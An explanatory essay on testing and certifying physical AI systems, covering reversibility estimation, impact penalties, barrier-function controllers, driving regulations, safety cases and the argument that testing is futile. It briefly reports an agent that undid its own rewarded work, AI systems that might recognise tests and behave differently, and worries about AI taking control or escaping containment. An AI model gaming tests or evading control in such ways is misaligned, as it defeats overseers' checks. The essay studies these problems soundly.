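*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) estimates reversibility without human labels by training a neural network to tell which of two shuffled observations from a recorded run came first. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) explains why this works. If a glass falls and shatters, the intact glass always comes before the broken one. A rubber ball bounces back, so an observation of the ball at table height comes before one of it on the floor only about half the time.

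The probability that the original state comes second can therefore serve as a reversibility score. It is 0 for the glass and about 0.5 for the ball. A program can penalise or veto actions with low scores.

In one experiment, the program vetoed some of the random movements of a simulated cart that had to balance a pole. With a suitable threshold, the cart kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps. Two standard learning methods without the veto reached at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. But the new agent could learn without dropping the pole only because the network had learned from recordings of another agent, which moved at random and had dropped the pole many times, after 20 steps on average.

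Order is also an imperfect sign of reversibility. If a robot always wipes the table before it opens the window, the network may treat this habit as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by using agents whose behaviour varies. They prove that if an agent takes every action with probability at least p, an action that can be undone in K steps has a score of at least p^K/2. In the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, undoing one push can take 17 moves. With p = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is practically the same as the score for shattering a glass. The network's actual estimates in *Sokoban* were accurate, so the guarantee is very pessimistic. *Learning to Undo* (2025) makes the related criticism that a fixed time window misses actions that take longer to undo.

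An object that has fallen out of reach causes the opposite problem, because it lies still and each observation looks like the one before. Shaik and Venkataraman point out that a network trained on the order of observations cannot distinguish such an object from one resting harmlessly on the table.

Not every irreversible action is bad. Ferret estimates that about half of all *Sokoban* levels require at least one, and a cooking robot that avoided all irreversible actions could never crack an egg. Someone therefore has to decide which irreversible actions are acceptable.

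### A penalty for changing what remains possible

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing what it could still achieve. The designer gives the agent its real task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counted slightly less. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

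R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for the real task and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose that a box blocks the shortest route across a small grid. The agent can push the box into a corner, from which it can never retrieve it, or walk around it. With three auxiliary goals and λ = 0.67, the calculation might look like this:

| | Do nothing | Step around the box | Push it into the corner |
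|---|---|---|---|
| Box in the centre | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Box beside the door | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Agent at the door | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Sum of changes | 0 | 0.03 | 1.60 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0.008 | 0.43 |

If crossing the grid earns a reward of 1, a few extra steps reduce the agent's score much less than the push does, so the agent walks around the box. None of the auxiliary goals is defined in terms of corners or damage.

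Turner and colleagues tested the method on five such grids. An ordinary agent pushed the box into the corner and, in another grid, bumped into a person. An agent that planned ahead with the penalty achieved the best outcome in all five. It used 30 random auxiliary goals, though as few as five could be enough.

Comparing an agent's effects with doing nothing can lead the agent to undo its own work. In one grid environment, an agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The researchers compared each outcome with a world in which the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken in that world, so the intact vase counted as a lasting change. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, and it fell off and broke. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that step solved this problem.

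The agents still needed to know what their actions would do. One version learned this by trial and error, moving at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 practice runs, so it could push the box into the corner many times while learning. The planning version had a perfect model of the grid, and no such model exists for a real kitchen. The penalty also protects only what the auxiliary goals depend on. A weeding robot with auxiliary goals about its tools and the paths between the beds would incur no penalty for removing the last rare orchid.

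The designer also has to choose λ. In these grids, an agent with λ above 1 never reached its goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. That limit is useful for outcomes like spilled water, but it still allows some failures, and even one may be too many if it kills someone.

### Limits enforced by a separate controller

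Engineers can also set a hard limit on a robot's speed, force or position and have a separate controller enforce it. The controller checks every command before it reaches the motors, so the limit holds even if the learned policy has never come near the danger.

The simplest limit is a maximum speed. Energy of movement increases with the square of speed, so slowing an arm from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s reduces the energy of an impact to a sixteenth. A control barrier function is more flexible, because it tightens the limit as the robot approaches a forbidden area. If h is the distance to the area, the controller can require

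speed towards the area ≤ α × h.

With α = 2 per second, the arm may approach the boundary at up to 1 m/s from 50 cm away and up to 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away, but may not cross it. The controller changes a command only when that command would break the rule.

Like the safe distance between cars, this guarantee depends on the constants. It assumes that the arm can brake as hard as the rule requires, which is 2 m/s² at 50 cm. If a heavy load limited its braking to 0.5 m/s², the arm would need a metre to stop from 1 m/s and would overshoot by half a metre.

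Researchers have added such controllers to vision-language-action models. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), one recent safety layer checks the model's movements for collisions while the robot runs, and another uses barrier functions to enforce limits that depend on what each object is. Neither requires changing the model. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) addresses the harder case of moving hazards.

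A controller can enforce only the limits people give it, using the positions its sensors measure. A robot arm can stay within every limit on speed and force while slowly tipping hot soup into someone's lap.

### Learning on a real robot arm

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combined learning with automatic intervention on a real robot arm. The arm practised five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A scheduling program chose between the policy being trained, a controller that steered the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and a programmed routine. A person could still take over.

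The policy periodically had to work without automatic help. It passed if it made enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The unassisted period became longer after several passes in a row, and shorter if the arm strayed too far or someone had to stop it for safety.

The trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of trials on average, compared with 83.67% for a method that relied on an operator to correct the arm. The human intervention rate during training fell from 54.03% to 0.77%. Automatic help can therefore replace most human corrections on these tasks. But these figures measure success and human effort, not damage avoided. The check on each unassisted period also depends on a demonstration by someone who already knew an acceptable way to do the task.

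### Staged exposure

Developers often let a system face greater dangers only after it has coped with smaller ones. A robot that unloads dishwashers might start in simulation, then handle plastic cups over a padded floor, then real glasses in one kitchen, and finally work in many homes. Each stage is useful evidence about the next only if whatever determines the harm stays similar:

| Move to the next stage | What must stay similar | What could mislead the tester |
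|---|---|---|
| Simulation to plastic cups | Friction, weight and delays in the controls | The simulated gripper never slips |
| Plastic cups to real glasses | The robot's grip and movements | The robot squeezes harder because glass is heavier |
| One kitchen to many homes | Layout, lighting, software and people's behaviour | The first kitchen had no children or pets |

Testers can learn about breakage without breaking anything if they measure a cause of it, such as grip force. A plastic cup survives almost any grip, so a tester learns little by counting broken cups. But if the robot never squeezes a cup with more than 20 newtons, and the weakest glass breaks at 60, the tester has some evidence that the robot won't break real glasses, as long as it grips them with similar force.

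In simulation, Shaik and Venkataraman trained a robot arm to move objects on a table without anyone resetting the scene. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object permanently out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. When they added a shelf that caught falling objects within the arm's reach, this share stayed at zero, although objects left the table just as often. With the shelf in place, a tester who counted only lost objects would have concluded that the robot was safe. Counting the objects that crossed the edge would have revealed the danger without any of them being lost.

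The robot's incentives also have to stay similar, so developers should penalise every fall. If they penalise only lost objects, a robot that practises with the shelf has no reason to keep things on the table. Some harms have no small version. A laboratory can test a filter with harmless dust, but this doesn't show how a modified fungus would spread outside.

### A smaller oracle problem

All these methods need a source of information about what is irreversible. Saunders and colleagues used a person's decisions, Grinsztajn and colleagues used recordings of earlier damage, and Turner and colleagues used practice or a perfect model. Barrier functions rely on limits that engineers write, and with staged exposure someone has to judge whether the stages are similar enough. If the source is wrong, the system can pass every check and still do irreversible harm.

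*REVERSAL-BENCH* includes a "reset oracle", which tests whether a simulated state can be reversed. It saves the state, tries recovery movements suited to the task, and then restores the saved state, a procedure that is possible only in a simulator. If no attempt succeeds, it labels the state irreversible. Shaik and Venkataraman describe the result as a lower bound on irreversibility, but the labels could also overstate it, because a failed search doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

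Avoiding an irreversible action is easier when the danger can be detected in advance, the relevant quantity can be measured, and stopping is safe. Keeping a robot arm out of a marked area meets all three conditions. The tester needs to know only where the arm is and where it must not go, not the best way to unload a dishwasher.

When stopping is safe, developers can also accept many false alarms. Ferret puts the share of irreversible actions in *Sokoban* at about 1%. Suppose 1% of a robot's actions are also irreversible, and a detector flags 99% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 actions, it would flag 99 irreversible ones and 495 harmless ones. A person could check these 594 instead of all 10,000, but the detector would still miss one irreversible action.

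The problem is no easier when the harm appears much later, when it builds up from many small actions, such as removing one orchid at a time, or when stopping is dangerous. Shaik and Venkataraman found that their safety mechanism could predict irreversible states accurately but mainly prevented them when the agent was still physically able to steer away. If a car detects the danger only after it has stopped on a railway crossing, it has to move off the crossing, and a controller that blocks movement would make an accident more likely.

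## How is a system approved when nothing can certify its behaviour as correct?

Regulators compare the system with a model of a human driver, or they review a safety case, which is the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe enough. The comparison doesn't require anyone to define ideal driving, but it only works for situations where a crash is about to happen. A safety case can cover everything else, but people have to judge whether it is convincing.

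### The competent and careful driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without further input from the driver. It requires that the system cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The manufacturer has to demonstrate this to a technical service, an organisation that carries out approval tests.

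Some of the regulation's requirements are exact. In the version that the legal database Lexploria reproduces, a car travelling at 60 km/h must stay at least 26.7 m behind the one in front. In conditions that the regulation doesn't specify, the system must do at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

An annex gives models of this driver. In one, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in dangerously and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². The system should avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided, and only has to make other crashes less severe.

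Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when another moves into its lane at 40 km/h. The gap shrinks by 6.4 m before the model driver brakes, by 2.9 m while the braking builds up, and by 0.7 m before the speeds match, a total of 10 m. A crash therefore counts against the system if the other car cut in 11 m ahead, but not if it cut in 9 m ahead. If the model driver took half a second longer to react, the limit would be almost 13 m and neither crash would count against it.

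Researchers applied the annex's two driver models to 38 recorded near-crashes in which another car cut in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the cases. A system judged against that model would have been excused for three crashes that the real drivers avoided. The other model generally braked much earlier than the real drivers.

The driver in the example can also only do nothing or brake fully. Careful people slow down earlier, for example when they see a queue in the next lane and expect someone to pull out. Regulation 157 separately requires "anticipatory behaviour", but a model that reacts only to emergencies can't be used to test for it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has the same limitation.

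### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses a model called NIEON, which represents a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. No real person is always this attentive, so the model is a stricter standard than the average driver Waymo uses in its crash comparison.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo compares its software with this model in situations where someone else causes the danger. It counts all collisions and, separately, those that cause injuries. The model responds more slowly when the danger develops more slowly. Waymo can make the standard stricter by shortening all the response times, which is similar to choosing a quicker group of drivers. The company therefore sets the standard its own software must meet, although it says it bases that standard on a minimum level of acceptable risk.

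Waymo also tested the NIEON model in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler. According to results it published in 2022, NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes when it replaced the responding driver, and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The software avoided only one more crash in every eight, and the set of crashes was small.

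In the Cruise case, choosing a reference driver with a shorter response time could have reversed the verdict. Exponent's human driver, who takes at least 2.0 seconds to respond, could not have stopped in time. Regulation 157's model driver, which is not meant for city streets, starts braking after 1.15 seconds, so it would probably have stopped in time if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision.

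Neither reference driver provides a way to judge whether the robotaxi should have moved after the impact, or to assess a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

### A safety case in miniature

A safety case combines test results with other evidence and explains why together they are enough. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) lists what a safety case for a low-speed automated vehicle should contain: a description of the vehicle and its use, a safety analysis, test results, evidence of good safety management, and an argument that all of this shows the vehicle is acceptably safe.

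Suppose that a developer wants to show that its car won't repeat the Cruise dragging. One fragment of the safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a collision, the car does not move while a person is underneath it |
| Argument | A separate controller blocks the motors until sensors under the car show that the space is clear |
| Evidence | In 600 track tests with dummies in different positions, the car never moved |
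| Assumption | The sensors detect real people as reliably as they detect the dummies |

By the rule of three, 600 tests without a failure show that the car would move in fewer than 0.5% of such cases, if the tests resemble real collisions. If the sensors miss people in wet clothes, the test results are still correct but the claim is false. Because the developer has written the assumption down, a reviewer can ask for tests that include people in wet clothes.

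HORIBA MIRA proposes that the manufacturer submit a safety case for the vehicle and the operator submit another for its use. The operator's safety case would have to cover the remote assistants, including wrong answers like the one that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. The University of York's *SACE*, a guide to safety arguments for autonomous systems, provides reusable argument patterns and includes a step for planning what the system should do outside the conditions it was designed for.

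### UL 4600 and ISO 21448

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists the topics it must address. An assessor checks whether the safety case's argument is complete and supported by the evidence, so a developer must at least consider the listed hazards to meet the standard. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or require a particular driving test.

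ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. The Cruise collision falls under ISO 21448 because Exponent found no malfunction that could have contributed to it.

The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers can redesign the system to deal with known hazards, and they search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. Nobody can count the unknown hazards, but the rate of new discoveries gives some indication of how many are left. If the last month of road tests revealed five new kinds of dangerous situation, there are probably more to find.

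Developers of automated driving systems now also have a more specific document, ISO/TS 5083 (ISO, 2025), which includes a description of the safety case.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two versions of the same requirements for automated driving. One is a global technical regulation, and the United States, China and the EU were among those that voted for it (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Such regulations are not binding, and each country decides whether to turn them into national law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

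The binding version, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in October 2026. The UN notified participating countries of the draft on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it could enter into force at the end of January 2027. Participating countries could then sell approved vehicles to one another without further checks, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

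Under this version, a national approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case, which must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers also need audited safety management and credible test methods, including any simulators they use, and must monitor their vehicles after release (UN News, 2026). A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said they rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

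The competent and careful driver is only a general concept here. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed change to the guidance that would ask manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept, without presuming that any one approach is better. This would let them adopt better driver models as researchers develop them. But two manufacturers could meet the same requirement with very different driver models, and a lenient authority's approval would be valid in other countries.

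The experts have not agreed on who counts as a road user. In May 2026, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Some other experts questioned whether cars should have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to discuss the proposal further in July.

### The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States

The EU has had its own approval procedure for driverless vehicles since 2022, but with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* starts to lift this limit with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The car must avoid hitting anything in its path, so the rule needs no reference driver to compare the car with. This requirement is practical because a slow car can usually stop in time.

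The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria for valet parking. In one test, someone places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, and the car has to stop. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The test can therefore confirm the manufacturer's description, but it doesn't show whether the car would miss a smaller child. The authority can demand additional tests, so a careful examiner could still find out.

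Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, guided by a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall than there would be without them. A vehicle can meet the first aim but not the second. If driverless cars crashed half as often per mile but people travelled three times as far in them, there would be 50% more crashes. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

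The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags, and states can require permits. NHTSA mostly judges driving behaviour after release, through investigations and recalls such as the one over school buses. NHTSA requested comments on the draft UN text, including its requirement for a safety case, in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Now that the forum has adopted the text, the United States is expected to start a process for incorporating it, but it can decide not to.

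### Robots

Robots have no equivalent of the competent and careful driver. Under the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, manufacturers assess the risks of most machines themselves. But an outside body has to examine a machine if a component with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near.

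This leaves a gap for robots run by vision-language-action models. If a conventional controller limits the arm's speed and force, and the model only decides how to unload the dishwasher, the model probably doesn't perform a safety function. In that case, this rule doesn't require anyone outside the company to judge the model's decisions.

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was last revised in 2025. The manufacturer and the company that installs the robot check quantities such as its stopping time, its speed and how hard it can press against a person. These tests have clear results, but a robot could pass them all and still pour bleach into a drinks bottle.

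Humanoid robots also need a different safe state. Cutting the power stops a robot arm bolted to the floor, but it may make a two-legged robot fall on someone. ISO has therefore been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to keep their balance.

### Can a safety case be too persuasive?

The company that wants approval usually writes the safety case, so it has an incentive to look for evidence that the system is safe and to stop once the document is convincing. This happened with a conventional aircraft, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

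Supporters of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can look for the missing evidence. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment, and under the UN rules an authority reviews the case. Such review helps only if the reviewers have the time, expertise and access to data to find mistakes. The Nimrod project also had an independent adviser, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to do its job properly.

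Monitoring after release is a check that doesn't depend on how well the safety case is written. UL 4600 requires developers to define indicators that show whether its claims still hold. In the fragment about the person under the car, staff could inspect the space under a sample of stopped cars and compare what they find with what the sensors reported. If the sensors had missed a dog or a bag, the developer would have a reason to doubt the assumption before a person was in danger.

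The developer has to recognise the assumption and write it down before defining such an indicator. Cruise's staff considered this kind of impact far-fetched, so a safety case at Cruise would probably not have had an indicator for it.

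## Is testing futile when consequences are open-ended?

Testing is not futile, but no finite set of tests can show that a system acting in the physical world is safe in every respect. People who call it futile argue roughly as follows:

1. A test informs us only about effects that someone observes and can judge.
2. The effects of a physical action have no fixed limit in time, place or kind.
3. Every finite set of tests therefore leaves some effects unexamined, and those may be the worst.
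4. So no finite set of tests supports the claim that a system is safe.

The conclusion is ambiguous. The argument is strong if "supports" means "proves", but the conclusion doesn't follow if "supports" means "makes more likely", because a test can rule out some ways of being dangerous without ruling out all of them.

### Who makes the argument

Jilk (2016) claims in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* that "attempts at validation are futile" for outcomes in the physical world. He uses "validation" to mean checking that an agent's rules of action lead to good outcomes, and "verification" for the narrower task of checking that the agent always follows those rules.

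Jilk's case against general verification relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can tell, for every possible agent, whether that agent will always follow a given set of rules. People can still prove this for particular agents, such as Jilk's example of an agent that never does anything.

He considers validation even harder, because it requires a model that connects the movements of motors with their consequences. Physics allows only limited prediction, and models of how people will react are much worse. A rule such as "never kill a human" doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to define killing, and no list of ways to kill is complete. He concludes that, to a significant extent, "we will simply have to take our chances".

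But Jilk claims only that validation can't give certainty about general AI, which is much weaker than claiming that validation is futile. He accepts that some of the methods he criticises may be useful in narrow domains, and that they may give some confidence that one approach is safer than another.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can have only probabilistic confidence even in mathematical proofs and software, and that their ability to verify intelligent agents is "at best limited". He had already written about the subject in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* also lists unverifiability among five reasons why complete control of advanced AI is unattainable.

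*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every acceptable case above a certain complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that can produce a description of the case. This doesn't rule out a verifier that correctly certifies many acceptable cases.

Remmelt Ellen, who has tried to summarise the ideas of Forrest Landry, makes a more physical argument. In *The Control Problem Unsolved or Unsolvable*, he distinguishes what a machine plans to do from the effects its components have on their surroundings. The machine usually doesn't track these effects. To control them, people have to detect and model them, predict where they lead, and correct them. Sensors and computers have limits, so this process covers only some of the effects.

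Selection has no such limit, according to Ellen. Any effect that helps the machines last or multiply can become more common, whether or not anyone measures it. Suppose factories that maintain themselves last longer in dry air. The ones that happen to dry out their surroundings would survive more often, although nobody gave them that goal. *Limits to Control*, a wiki page that Ellen edited in 2025, describes limits of this kind as absolute, not just practical.

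One reply is that very good error correction would solve the problem. Ellen answers that people with a background in pure mathematics or physics often underestimate what error correction involves in practice. Even if he is right, the argument applies only to fully autonomous machines over the long term. A robotaxi that people build, repair and can withdraw is not subject to the same kind of selection. The argument also needs an estimate of how fast selection would work compared with correction, since selection may be too weak to matter.

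### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the best historical support for the futility argument. Their developers asked sensible questions and got mostly correct answers, yet missed a worldwide danger.

Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could burn, explode or poison people if they leaked. Around 1930, Thomas Midgley and Albert Henne of General Motors looked for a replacement. They tested each candidate for boiling point, flammability and toxicity, according to the magazine *Invention & Technology*. The most promising was dichlorodifluoromethane, later known as Freon or CFC-12.

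The US Bureau of Mines then studied how dichlorodifluoromethane affected health. Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930), in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, explain that health and explosion hazards received "primary attention" because the new gas was meant to reduce them. Underwriters' Laboratories exposed groups of 12 guinea pigs to such gases for up to two hours, and observed or dissected them within the next ten days. In a 1933 experiment described in the National Academies' *Fluorocarbon 12*, animals breathed the gas at 840 parts per million for eight hours a day, five days a week, for six weeks. They showed no signs of toxicity, although there were some changes in their tissues. Repeated exposure to higher concentrations did affect the nervous system, so the tests could find the kind of harm they were designed to detect.

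Production of the two main CFCs rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974 (Schummer 2020, *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*). In 1971, the British scientist James Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica with a detector he had invented and found CFCs in the air all the way. Two years later he wrote that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard", as *The Discovery of Global Warming* reports.

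In 1974, Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, described one. CFCs are so stable that they may stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years, which gives them time to drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms, which react with ozone, the gas that protects life on land from most of the sun's dangerous ultraviolet light:

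Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom again, so it can destroy more ozone. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also made them dangerous. The paper appeared 44 years after the Bureau of Mines report. Rowland (1987) later called it the first detailed report on the chemical reactions that affect these gases after their release.

Even extending the six-week toxicity experiment to 40 years would not have revealed the gas's effect on ozone 20 km above the guinea pigs. The leak from one refrigerator also has no measurable effect on the ozone layer. According to Schummer, no chemist at the time imagined that a compound could have the potential to deplete ozone.

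Even measuring the right quantity did not immediately reveal the damage. A NASA satellite had been observing ozone since 1978, but its operators seem to have mistaken the unusually low values over Antarctica for measurement errors. In 1985, researchers at a British ground station reported the Antarctic "ozone hole", a seasonal loss of up to 50% of the ozone there. Measurements did not confirm a worldwide decrease until 1988.

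But the history also contradicts the first premise of the futility argument, that tests tell us nothing about effects nobody has observed. Molina and Rowland made their prediction in four months, using data that others had already published, including laboratory measurements of how fast chemicals react. They used a theory of the atmosphere to connect those measurements with an effect nobody had seen. The prediction was also useful before anyone could confirm it, since the United States banned most CFC spray cans in December 1978.

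The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) draws a similar distinction from a series of case studies. Some harmful consequences could not have been foreseen, but in many other cases people ignored clear warnings. The futility argument applies to the unforeseeable consequences, while the ignored warnings are a reason to take test results more seriously.

### What a finite set of tests can establish

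A single failure can refute a claim that a system is safe, even if many of the system's other effects remain unknown. If a manufacturer claims that its robot never grips with more than 20 newtons, one reliable measurement of 30 newtons disproves the claim. Weyuker defended testing without a full oracle for much the same reason.

If a test could have revealed a fault, passing it is also evidence that the fault is absent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a robot has a fault that would show up in 10% of its runs. If the fault were present, the chance of seeing nothing in 30 runs would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. After 30 clean runs, the chance that the robot has the fault is therefore

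0.5 × 0.042 / (0.5 × 0.042 + 0.5) ≈ 4%.

If there is also a 1% chance of an unrelated hazard that these runs could never reveal, that chance stays at 1% however many more runs of the same kind the robot passes. The tests still raise the probability that the robot is safe.

A comparison with an alternative doesn't require a complete list of effects either, as long as the effects left out are similar on both sides. This is most likely when the new system resembles the one it replaces. A driverless taxi and the same car with a human driver wear down the same tyres and use the same roads, so many of their unlisted effects cancel out. CFCs and ammonia are chemically different refrigerants, and comparing their fire and poisoning risks would have favoured CFCs without revealing the danger to the ozone layer.

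Physical limits can rule out some harms. If a robot arm has 10 kg of moving parts and never exceeds 0.25 m/s, its kinetic energy is at most about 0.3 joules, roughly what an apple gains by falling 30 cm. That is too little to knock down a wall, but the arm can still turn on a gas tap, because a small movement can release energy stored elsewhere. Developers therefore also have to limit what the robot can reach.

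The number of machines matters too. If 100 robots each leak one gram of lubricant a day, they release about 37 kg a year, and most harm from the leak will stay small and local. Ten million robots would release 3,650 tonnes. A small trial limits harm that grows with the number of machines, but it may therefore not reveal what a large fleet will do. Limiting the number of machines also doesn't contain anything that spreads by itself.

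### Drugs, bridges and machines that choose

The futility argument may be too strong, because it would also apply to drugs and bridges. Their effects have no fixed limit either, and nobody can test all of them, but few people conclude that drug trials and load calculations are useless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Once engineers had a better theory, the rate fell below 0.4% per decade, even though they still could not list every effect of a bridge.

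A defender of the argument can reply that drugs and bridges change slowly and don't choose their actions. Developers may update a robot's software a week after a test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system, unlike a bridge, might detect features unique to a test and behave differently there. People may also change their behaviour around the machine, for example by driving more aggressively near driverless cars.

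The differences raised in this reply are real, but they give a different reason for distrusting tests. Even the effects that testers examined may not occur at the same rate later. Developers can reduce this problem by repeating tests after each update and making tests harder to recognise, though Yudkowsky's worry about a system's first real opportunity to take control would remain.

CFCs, however, did not adapt or make choices, so the best historical example for the futility argument does not involve the supposedly decisive differences between AI systems and earlier technologies. Unlisted effects are a problem for any new technology that people use on a large scale, and AI systems that adapt to their surroundings add a second problem.

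### A proof instead of a test

Dalrymple and colleagues agree that tests alone can't guarantee safety. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", a family of methods that would replace or supplement tests with a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof. It has three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
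- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which no set of tests can. Suppose that a robot arm moves at up to 0.4 m/s and always stops within half a second of detecting someone too close. In the world model, people can walk in any direction at up to 1.6 m/s. While the arm is stopping, it travels at most 0.2 m and the person at most 0.8 m. If the arm begins stopping whenever someone comes within 1 m, it will have stopped by the time they could touch, whichever path the person takes.

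Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this way of modelling people where precise prediction is impossible. The model includes a range of possible behaviour, and the proof has to hold for all of it. The guarantee covers only collisions. Like the safe distance between cars, it depends on the assumed limits, so it no longer holds if someone stumbles towards the arm at 3 m/s.

They give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, a property proved for n steps will hold in reality with a probability of at least

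(1 − ε)ⁿ.

As with the risk of irreversible actions, small chances add up. If ε is one in a million and a robot makes ten decisions a second, the lower limit on the probability falls to 37% after about 28 hours, though the real probability may be much higher. Estimating ε also requires observing how often the model is wrong, so the proof still depends on tests.

Another reply is that an AI would need to predict the world reliably to carry out complicated plans against people, so adequate models must be possible. This is somewhat persuasive for a deliberate takeover, but it doesn't apply to accidental harm, since CFC manufacturers damaged the ozone layer without any model of it.

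Every safety method makes assumptions about the world. A world model makes those assumptions explicit, as does a good safety case, but stating an assumption doesn't show that it is correct.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. His example is the lander that put NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but the tool could not guarantee a safe landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. About half of these missions have failed, so removing every software fault would still leave a failure rate of about 40%.

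Biology is much harder to model. One proposed use of guaranteed safe AI is to limit the risk from machines that make DNA. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person requires simulating the whole body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the necessary proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

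Dickson adds that a proof describes a design, and the actual machine may have a defective part or a hidden modification. Someone has to keep inspecting the machine to know that the proof still applies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, gives the example of a laboratory sensor that reports a plausible but wrong number after a calibration fault. According to the survey, automatic checks are strongest where the state is structured, as in a database or a device that locks when a door is open.

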